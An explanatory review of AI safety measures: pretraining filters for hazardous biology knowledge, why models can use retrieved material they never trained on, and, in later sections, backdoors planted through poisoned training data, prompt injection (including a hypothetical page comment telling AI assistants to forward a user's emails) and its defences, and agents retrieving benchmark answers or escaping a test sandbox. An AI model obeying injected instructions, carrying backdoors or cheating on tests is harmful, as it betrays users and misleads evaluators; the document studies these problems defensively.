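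The team mainly compared two versions. The strong filter skips the classifier and discards everything the blocklist flags, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The weak filter uses the classifier in the final phase and discards 4.96% of documents there. The team deliberately set both filters to remove too much. When it tried discarding only flagged documents that the classifier scored above 0.5, it removed 0.94% of the main data. By the classifier's scores, roughly nine in ten of the documents that the strong filter discarded were probably harmless.

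Filtering took little compute. Building the classifier and running both stages over all the data took 2.62 × 10²⁰ calculations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² needed to train a model. Using the classifier only in the final phase reduced this to 0.61%. About half of the compute behind the 0.83% figure was used to have a language model write extra examples for the classifier, which a developer wouldn't have to repeat for its next model.

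Testing directly for dangerous knowledge would be risky, so the team used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. Each question has four options, so guessing at random should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

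| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky biology, multiple choice (868 questions) | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Risky biology, answers rated separately (1,076 questions) | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did no better than guessing on the harder version. They scored about ten percentage points above chance on the ordinary multiple-choice questions, so either some knowledge survived or the models could still spot likely answers without it. Filtering hardly changed their general ability. However, the unfiltered model scored only 43% on the multiple-choice questions, so the filter had little knowledge to remove.

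The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the relevant papers for 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training. Those safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of chosen subjects.

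O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands more. They expect an attacker's main obstacle to be getting good training material, because the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make. That obstacle would largely disappear if someone published a suitable dataset.

Finally, the team tested whether the models could use the missing information when given it. The team had a language model write a question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in their context. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using it, but no combination of defences worked when the team fine-tuned a model and then gave it the abstract.

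### Filtering single words and phrases

A filter that keeps or removes whole documents wastes useful text. If an article about indoor farming briefly mentions salmonella, a filter for medical content must either discard the whole article or leave the medical part in. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the relevant tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

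Ordinary training counts the loss on every token. Rathi and Radford gave each token a switch, *m*, set to 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others:

*L* = −Σ *m*<sub>t</sub> ln *p*<sub>t</sub>

where *p*<sub>t</sub> is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position *t*. A medical token adds nothing to this loss, so the model gets no practice at predicting it, but it can still read the token as part of the surrounding text. In a stricter version, which they call removal, they also replaced the token with a blank marker so that the model never read it. A small classifier decided which tokens were medical, and it disagreed with the reference labels about 11% of the time.

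The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents filtered instead, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and its free-form medical answers were at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. It did slightly worse in biology and showed no measurable loss in other subjects. The effect grew with model size, though even the largest model was tiny by 2026 standards.

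Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text it took to fine-tune each model back to the unfiltered model's level. The largest token-removal model needed 13 times as much text as a model treated with RMU, a leading unlearning method, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues found that document filtering had a far larger advantage over other safeguards. The two studies used different subjects, attacks and measures of recovery, so the size of this benefit is still uncertain.

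Filtering might also leave a model unable to recognise the questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The token-removal model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing other questions notably more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

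Labelling mistakes are a more serious weakness. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to the labels, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more borderline text, but the model then loses more of its other abilities.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing precise knowledge than for preventing general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues point out that filtering out toxic text hasn't reliably made models safer, and suggest that a model doesn't need specialised facts to be abusive. Filtering has a similar limit in image generators. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that models trained without any images labelled unsafe still produced some unsafe images, and did so more often after fine-tuning on only safe ones.

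### What developers do now

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a classifier to identify material about weapons of mass destruction and compared models trained with and without that material. Removing it lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25% guessing rate as knowledge: (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33. Tests of harmless abilities showed no significant loss.

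The classifier that scored highest on the Anthropic team's artificial test documents did badly on real data. When the team added it as a second check, the finished model's score on harmful questions rose slightly. A developer therefore can't be sure that a filter works until it has trained a model on the filtered data.

Other developers give fewer details. In its documentation for gpt-oss, its open-weight model, OpenAI says it filtered the training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that no leading developer had explained exactly what it filtered, how much it removed or how it judged success. In 2026, *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, an AI newsletter, listed the training data and methods behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed, although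 Anthropic says the model has safety classifiers.

Some recent open-weight models have no filter aimed at weapons knowledge. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), published with the 501-billion-weight Beam model, describes filters for personal data and sexual content and says future filtering will include detection "for individual harms". Beam scored 61% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, the highest of 13 open-weight models. A score of 31% would beat the median expert answering questions in their own field.

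All 13 models passed that mark, including gpt-oss, and the lowest score was 48.3%. So OpenAI's filter left gpt-oss with much knowledge close to the subject the filter was meant to exclude. The test covers legitimate laboratory skills as well as risky ones, so this doesn't prove that the filter failed. But it suggests that filters at this scale remove much less than one might expect from the experiments on small models.

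Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as limited because the model adds little to what comparable open-weight models already provide. This reasoning is fair for a single release, but if every developer follows it, none has much reason to be the first to filter its training data.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls filtering training data the preferred safeguard for specialised biology models. For example, the training data for Evo 2, which works with DNA sequences, leaves out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Researchers have nevertheless improved some of Evo 2's risky abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing data.

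Researchers are also looking for alternatives to filtering. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tries to confine dangerous knowledge to a small set of weights that the developer can delete, partly because huge datasets are hard to label accurately. *DETER* (2026) uses the unwanted documents during training to make the model harder to fine-tune on them later.

### Why a model can use what it never learned

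Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, set out the main argument against relying on any of these methods alone. Language models can learn from their context, picking up a new definition or procedure from the text in front of them. Anyone who puts the missing information in the context can therefore bring back the ability that the developer removed. Shumailov and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, called this "ununlearning" and expressed it roughly as follows:

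*M*(*X*) ≈ *M̂*(prompt + *X*)

Here *M* is the original model, *X* is some forbidden material, and *M̂* is the model after the developer has removed *X*. With a suitable prompt, *M̂* responds to *X* much as *M* would.

They illustrate this with animals. Suppose a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is a big striped animal that gallops. The developer then removes everything about tigers. The model still has "cat", "big" and "striped", because it needs them for other animals, so a user can restore the idea of a tiger with one sentence. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "striped" too, and the model would then no longer understand zebras.

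The argument holds even if unlearning works perfectly. It applies equally to a pretraining filter, because a model that had never trained on the material could still read about tigers. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to control what a model does must also filter requests and answers. They were discussing dangerous knowledge and explicitly set aside unlearning for privacy.

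*UnUnlearning* gave examples but no experiment. A year later, *Deep Ignorance* ran one with biology abstracts, and it is now widely accepted that knowledge removed from training can be supplied later. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, lists online retrieval among the reasons filtering can't guarantee safety.

### When reading makes up for missing training

In practice, the argument depends first on whether a search tool can find the missing material. *Deep Ignorance* gave each model the right abstract, whereas a search tool has to locate it. Much of what a filter removes should be findable, because the developer collected it from the web or from published papers. Exceptions include pages that have since disappeared and books that no search engine shows in full. Secret or unpublished research is harder to find, but it was probably never in the training data,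 so filtering makes little difference to it.

O'Brien and colleagues observe that if a model can find something by searching, a person can too, so the model may add little danger. That is reassuring if the danger lies mainly in access to facts, but *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives more weight to the risk that models reduce the time, skill and judgement a non-expert needs to turn scattered information into a plan. It therefore proposes testing whether people make better plans with a model than with public tools alone. If this is the greater danger, a filter that removes only facts does not address it, because the model can still help a person use the facts that search provides.

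The argument also assumes that the model can use the material without background knowledge. The questions in *Deep Ignorance* were easy for any careful reader of the abstract, so they tested comprehension more than expertise. Answering them doesn't show that a filtered model could adapt a procedure or work out why an experiment had failed. In Rathi and Radford's study, models without medical training could repeat medical words from a question but almost never used them correctly, so a medical paper would be of little use to them.

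However, those models were very small, and their filter removed a whole field. A developer that wants to sell a useful model will usually remove only a narrow subject and keep the surrounding biology and chemistry, which the model needs to understand a retrieved paper. Rathi and Radford themselves warn that large models may learn a dangerous skill from a few examples supplied by a search tool. The assumption is therefore sound for a capable model with a narrow filter, but doubtful for a weak model with a broad one. The argument in *UnUnlearning* gets stronger as models become more capable.

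Other safeguards could stop the model from using what it finds. A model may refuse to search or to answer, and its provider can block the page or the reply. But *COMPASS* (2026) found that connecting models to search sharply increased their rate of harmful answers, and that a series of searches can be harmful together even when each looks harmless. The paper's training method made search agents safer with little loss of usefulness. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) found that common checks on web addresses, pages and answers reduced but did not eliminate the extra harm from web retrieval.

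### Open weights as a special case

With an open-weight model, the user decides which safeguards to run. Someone who downloads Beam can connect it to any search tool or folder of documents, and no provider sees the requests. Circuit breaking stays in the weights and hinders the model's use of retrieved text, but O'Brien and colleagues defeated it with fine-tuning. A pretraining filter is therefore the most durable protection an open-weight developer has, although the developer cannot control what text users supply to the model.

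The filter still has some value in this situation because a would-be attacker must find the right documents and judge whether they are reliable, which an unfiltered model might do for them. This should stop more casual or unskilled people than experts, and unskilled people stand to gain the most from a model's help.

Filtering matters less for a model that people can use only through its developer's service, because the developer can check requests and answers. It is still useful as a backup. Rathi and Radford point out that a filtered model would have to reason at length about an unfamiliar subject before it could help, which would give the developer more text to check for problems.

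### The two kinds of filter compared

| | Pretraining filter | Checks on requests, retrieved text and answers |
|---|---|---|
| What it screens | Training documents or tokens | What users ask, what the system reads and what it writes |
| When it runs | Before training | Each time someone uses the system |
| Cost | Under 1% of training compute in *Deep Ignorance*, plus some loss of related knowledge | Extra computing for every request, plus blocked answers to harmless questions |
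| Information about the user's purpose | None | The conversation, and sometimes the user's account |
| Correcting a wrongful removal or block | Train further on the text, or supply it in the context | Change the rule or have a second system review the case |
| Correcting a miss | Retrain, or try unlearning | Change the rule, though the answer has already gone out |

The most basic limitation of a pretraining filter is that it has no information about a reader's purpose. The same paper may help one reader develop a vaccine and another cause harm, but the filter has to keep it or remove it for everyone. A check on a conversation has more context, and reviewing several conversations together adds more still. Anthropic found that its classifier for nuclear weapons content had flagged some harmless discussions of current events, which a further step identified correctly by reviewing several flagged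 conversations together.

The system still has incomplete information about a user's purpose, because users can lie or spread a project over several accounts. A check on the request runs before the system has read anything, so it can miss an innocent question that leads to a dangerous page. A check on the page may block material that almost every reader needs for good reasons. A check on the answer is the closest substitute for a pretraining filter, because it covers dangerous text whether the model learned it in training or has just read it.

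Anthropic's classifiers assess an answer token by token and can stop it partway through, according to an Anthropic paper quoted by Willison, a software developer. The paper also says that Anthropic can adapt to new threats by updating the written rules behind the classifiers. By contrast, a developer that finds a gap in its pretraining filter has to train another model, and people may keep using the old one for years.

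Safeguards that act during use also miss some harmful requests and interfere with some harmless ones. In Reflection AI's tests, Beam, which has been trained to refuse harmful requests, refused or redirected 88.9% of them but complied with only 81.5% of harmless ones. Shumailov and colleagues add that a refusal can itself help a malicious user by revealing which recipes are worth pursuing. A model that lacks the knowledge gives less of a hint.

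A provider can also combine filtered training with retrieval to control who gets the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model on filtered data and connecting it to a restricted database only for trusted users, such as vetted biologists. The model's ability to use unfamiliar documents weakens the filter against attackers, but here it would let the provider restore knowledge for one user without retraining the model, and withdraw it by closing that user's access. This works only while the provider controls both the weights and the database, and it wouldn't stop other users from finding the same papers through a web search.

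## Screening what an agent reads: injected instructions and test answers

A provider that checks retrieved pages for dangerous knowledge can also check them for hostile text planted to change what an AI system does, and for answers to a test the system is taking. Both can also reach a model through its training data, where they do different harm and need different remedies.

### Poisoned training data

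In data poisoning, an attacker publishes documents hoping that a developer will train on them. The attacker often wants to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it.

Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens of hostile text for a model trained on 260 billion tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The larger models also trained on more clean text.

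The team measured the effect with perplexity, which is calculated from the probability *p*<sub>t</sub> of each of *N* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*<sub>t</sub>)

A perplexity of 50 means the text is as unpredictable, on average, as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

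Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the effect of a given number of poisoned ones.

The study shows that an attacker needs much less text than researchers had assumed, but it doesn't demonstrate a complete attack on a commercial chatbot. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might take more documents. The study didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. A real attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters.

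### The same text on a retrieved page

Suppose a reader asks an agent to summarise "Snow Fall", and a comment below the article instructs AI assistants to forward the reader's private emails. That one comment would almost certainly have no effect in a training set, but it may be enough to make the agent forward the emails if the agent reads it while it has access to them. Putting instructions in text that a model reads as data is called prompt injection.

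Prompt injection is also quicker than poisoning training data, and easier to adjust. An attacker can try an injection on an agent the same day they plant it and reword it if it fails. They can also add it to a page after the page has passed a security check. With poisoned training data, they may wait months for a developer to train a model, and may never learn whether the dataset included their documents.

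Poisoning does more lasting damage than injection, because a backdoor is in every copy of the model and the developer may have to retrain to be sure of removing it. An injection normally stops working once the page leaves the context, though it can last longer if the agent copies the instruction into its long-term notes.

Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites the real example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an injection extract data without the user clicking on anything.

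### Why models confuse data with instructions

Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. A database, for example, can accept a customer's name as a parameter, which it never runs as a command. A language model instead receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the retrieved page as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, but the model treats the parts differently only because it learned to from examples. Any part of the context can influence the next word, which is also why the model can use retrieved information.

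An agent also can't tell from a page's wording alone whether to follow the instructions in it. If a user asks an agent to install a program by following the maker's guide, the agent should do what the guide says. An agent that ignored every instruction in retrieved text would be safer but much less useful. Agents therefore have to judge whether an instruction serves the user's request, and an attacker can write one that seems to.

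Developers therefore train models to rank instructions by source, with the developer's rules above the user's requests and both above anything in a web page. OpenAI distinguishes direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's rules, from indirect ones, in which the instruction comes from outside material. Indirect attacks are the concern in retrieval, because they usually harm the user.

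### Defences for retrieved text

One defence is to label untrusted text. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to isolate outside material. The software might, for instance, put a special character between all the words of a web page to mark the whole text as coming from outside. The label works only if the model treats the marked text as untrusted.

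A stricter design gives the page to a separate model that has no tools and can return only values in a fixed form, such as a price and a date. The agent that spends the money never reads the page, so instructions hidden there can't reach it, though they might still make the separate model return the wrong price. This design suits price comparisons better than open-ended research, where the agent needs to read the sources themselves.

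Developers also train models on examples of attacks. OpenAI built a model called GPT-Red to write injections and used them in training GPT-5.6, but has not released GPT-Red to the public. But Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may be the same one repeated.

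Classifiers add a check outside the main model by scanning pages before the agent reads them or reviewing the agent's actions before it takes them. Anthropic notes that any web page, advertisement or embedded document might contain an injection, and that a browser agent can fill in forms and download files. In late 2025 the company tested its Chrome extension against an automated attacker that combined many known techniques. About 1% of attacks succeeded against the improved safeguards, a rate that PYMNTS describes as a meaningful risk.

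Limiting an agent's permissions works even when nobody detects the attack. An injection can steal private data only if the agent can both see the data and send it somewhere. An agent that only reads news sites has nothing private to leak, and an agent that reads email can't leak it without being able to send anything or open new web addresses. These limits make agents less convenient, since people want agents that can use their accounts.

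Agents can also ask the user before taking an important step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on simulated office work with and without a policy that tells the model when to ask. The policy cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. With the policy, Astra's rate of leaking data rose slightly, from 4.3% to 4.5%. These tests covered many kinds of mistakes, so they don't isolate the effect on injection. A rule about approval is more reliable when software outside the model enforces it, as with limits set by websites. People who get too many approval requests may approve them without reading, so it makes sense to save them for actions that have serious consequences or are hard to undo.

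### How often attacks succeed

Developers' own reports show a large improvement during 2026. The table gives figures published between February and October.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Operating a computer through its screen, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Gray Swan's attacks | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
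| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Gray Swan's attacks | 8.5% after 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 2.87% |

The Opus 4.6 figure comes from VentureBeat, the Opus 5 figures from The Decoder, and the figures for the two Sol models from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and Cross. All four sources reported the developers' own tests. Gray Swan is an outside company that tests AI systems against attacks. Its results for Opus 5 and Astra may come from different sets of attacks, so they don't show which model is safer.

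OpenAI's 0.21% is probably too optimistic as a guide to new attacks, because the company used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it. The number of attempts matters too. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If attempts were independent, a 0.21% success rate per attempt would give a 3.1% chance of at least one success after 15 attempts and 88% after 1,000. Gray Swan's 8.5% is well above 3.1%, which suggests that its attacks were harder for Astra to resist than OpenAI's own. Real attempts aren't independent, though. Without safeguards, the first attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time, so 200 independent attempts would almost certainly have included a success. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so the model withstood every attempt in some scenarios.

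The same model can also be much safer in one product than in another. In a constrained coding environment, 200 injection attempts against Opus 4.6 all failed. Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which people emailed a test agent running on Opus 4.6 and tried to make it reveal a secret, and none of about 6,000 attempts worked. The agent had a short list of things it must never do because of an email, which is easier to follow than a general duty to judge every web page.

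As TechRepublic notes, none of these percentages is the probability of a real break-in, which depends on how many attackers try and what the agent has access to. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and the later figures don't contradict this. But they suggest that a casual attacker now has little chance against the best models, while a persistent one may still succeed against an agent with broad permissions.

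### Canary strings

Test answers can reach a model without an attacker planting them. Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and many benchmarks are on the public web with their answers. A model trained on those pages may score well by remembering the answers. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, found strong evidence of this in GPT models. The models' success on programming and mathematics problems was related to when the problems came out and how often they appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub.

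A canary string is a long random code that a benchmark's makers put in its files. Developers can search their training data for the string and discard every document that contains it. If a model can complete the string, its developer probably trained it on a document containing it. Roberts and colleagues list canary strings among the "partial attempts" to deal with contamination. Developers can ignore the strings, as they can robots.txt, and a search for the string misses questions that someone has copied into a forum post without it.

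A canary string doesn't stop an agent from finding the answers online during a test. Developers look for the string when they prepare training data, but an ordinary search tool doesn't. In the IETF's draft, the string would amount to `train-ai=n` with no statement about `ai-use`. An evaluator could set the search tool to drop pages that contain the string, but the tool would still return copies that had lost it, and a search snippet might show the answer without the string.

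Writing new questions after a model's training cutoff doesn't prevent the model from finding answers during a test once the questions are online. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that no remedy applied to training data can prevent this. A benchmark's makers therefore can't certify that it is free of contamination, and whoever runs the test has to record for each run whether the model could access the answers.

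### Answers found during a test

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (*Search-Time Data Contamination*, 2025) measured how often search agents retrieve copies of the benchmarks they are being tested on. They gave three of Perplexity's agents questions from SimpleQA, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-written questions. They marked a question as contaminated if the agent had retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. This happened for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% in GPQA. In one case an agent dropped its own calculation and used the answer it had found.

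Agents might do better on contaminated questions because those questions are easier. To test this, the team blocked Hugging Face and asked the same questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the total score on Humanity's Last Exam would fall by only about half a point (3.4% of 15). That could change close rankings, but it does not explain most of the gain from search.

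The 3% figure isn't a general rate. The study looked for copies only on Hugging Face, and agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved links to that site, possibly because their tools couldn't read its dataset pages. Limiting the search to pages published before each benchmark lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, which suggests that later pages on other sites had also raised scores.

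Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for contamination more widely, using six medical benchmarks and an AI judge that decided whether a retrieved page gave the answer. Their main agent, Tongyi Deep Research, found answers online to nearly a quarter of the questions from MedMCQA, an older benchmark, and got 97.5% of those questions right. On MedQA, it found answers to under 3% of the questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research, however, visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions. Contamination therefore depends heavily on the agent as well as the benchmark.

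Wang and colleagues say that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, based on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They report that the agent found an explicit answer to only three of those questions, so copied answers can account for at most two percentage points. The rest may come from partial clues or from differences in difficulty between the questions they compared.

Developers have started to correct their own results. Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's multi-agent score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, from 86.81% to 86.57% after an improved check flagged 11 questions that the agents had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic added the leaked sources to a blocklist and reran those questions. The agents still got eight right, which shows that finding a leaked answer doesn't prove an agent couldn't have worked it out.

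CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, has found similar behaviour in its own tests. Models looked up walkthroughs for hacking challenges and newer versions of code they were supposed to fix. CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it used AI reviewers to check them against a list of known ways to cheat.

Cutting off internet access prevents most of this, but it also rules out testing an agent's ability to search. Isolation can also fail. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models escaped the sealed environment of a cybersecurity test.

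### Judging a page for one task

Unlike a training filter, a check at reading time can take the task into account. Past medical exam questions and answers are useful to a student who is revising, but an agent being tested on the same questions shouldn't see them. An article that quotes injection attacks is useful to a security analyst, provided the agent treats the quotations as examples. The check can also depend on what the agent is about to do. For example, it might let the agent use an unfamiliar website in a summary but not take the account number for a payment from it.

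Mistakes are also easier to correct at retrieval than in training. Anthropic could block the leaked BrowseComp pages and rerun the questions. If the model had trained on the answers, blocking the pages wouldn't have helped, and the transcript would have shown no suspicious search. Checking retrieved pages also can't remove a backdoor from a poisoned model. The check may miss the phrase that triggers the backdoor, because the phrase can look harmless to a classifier that wasn't built to detect it.

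A classifier that looks for instructions will also miss false claims on a page. If a seller publishes invented test results for a product, an agent may recommend the product while still following its user's instructions. The agent can compare the results with other sources, but that helps little if those sources copied them from the seller.
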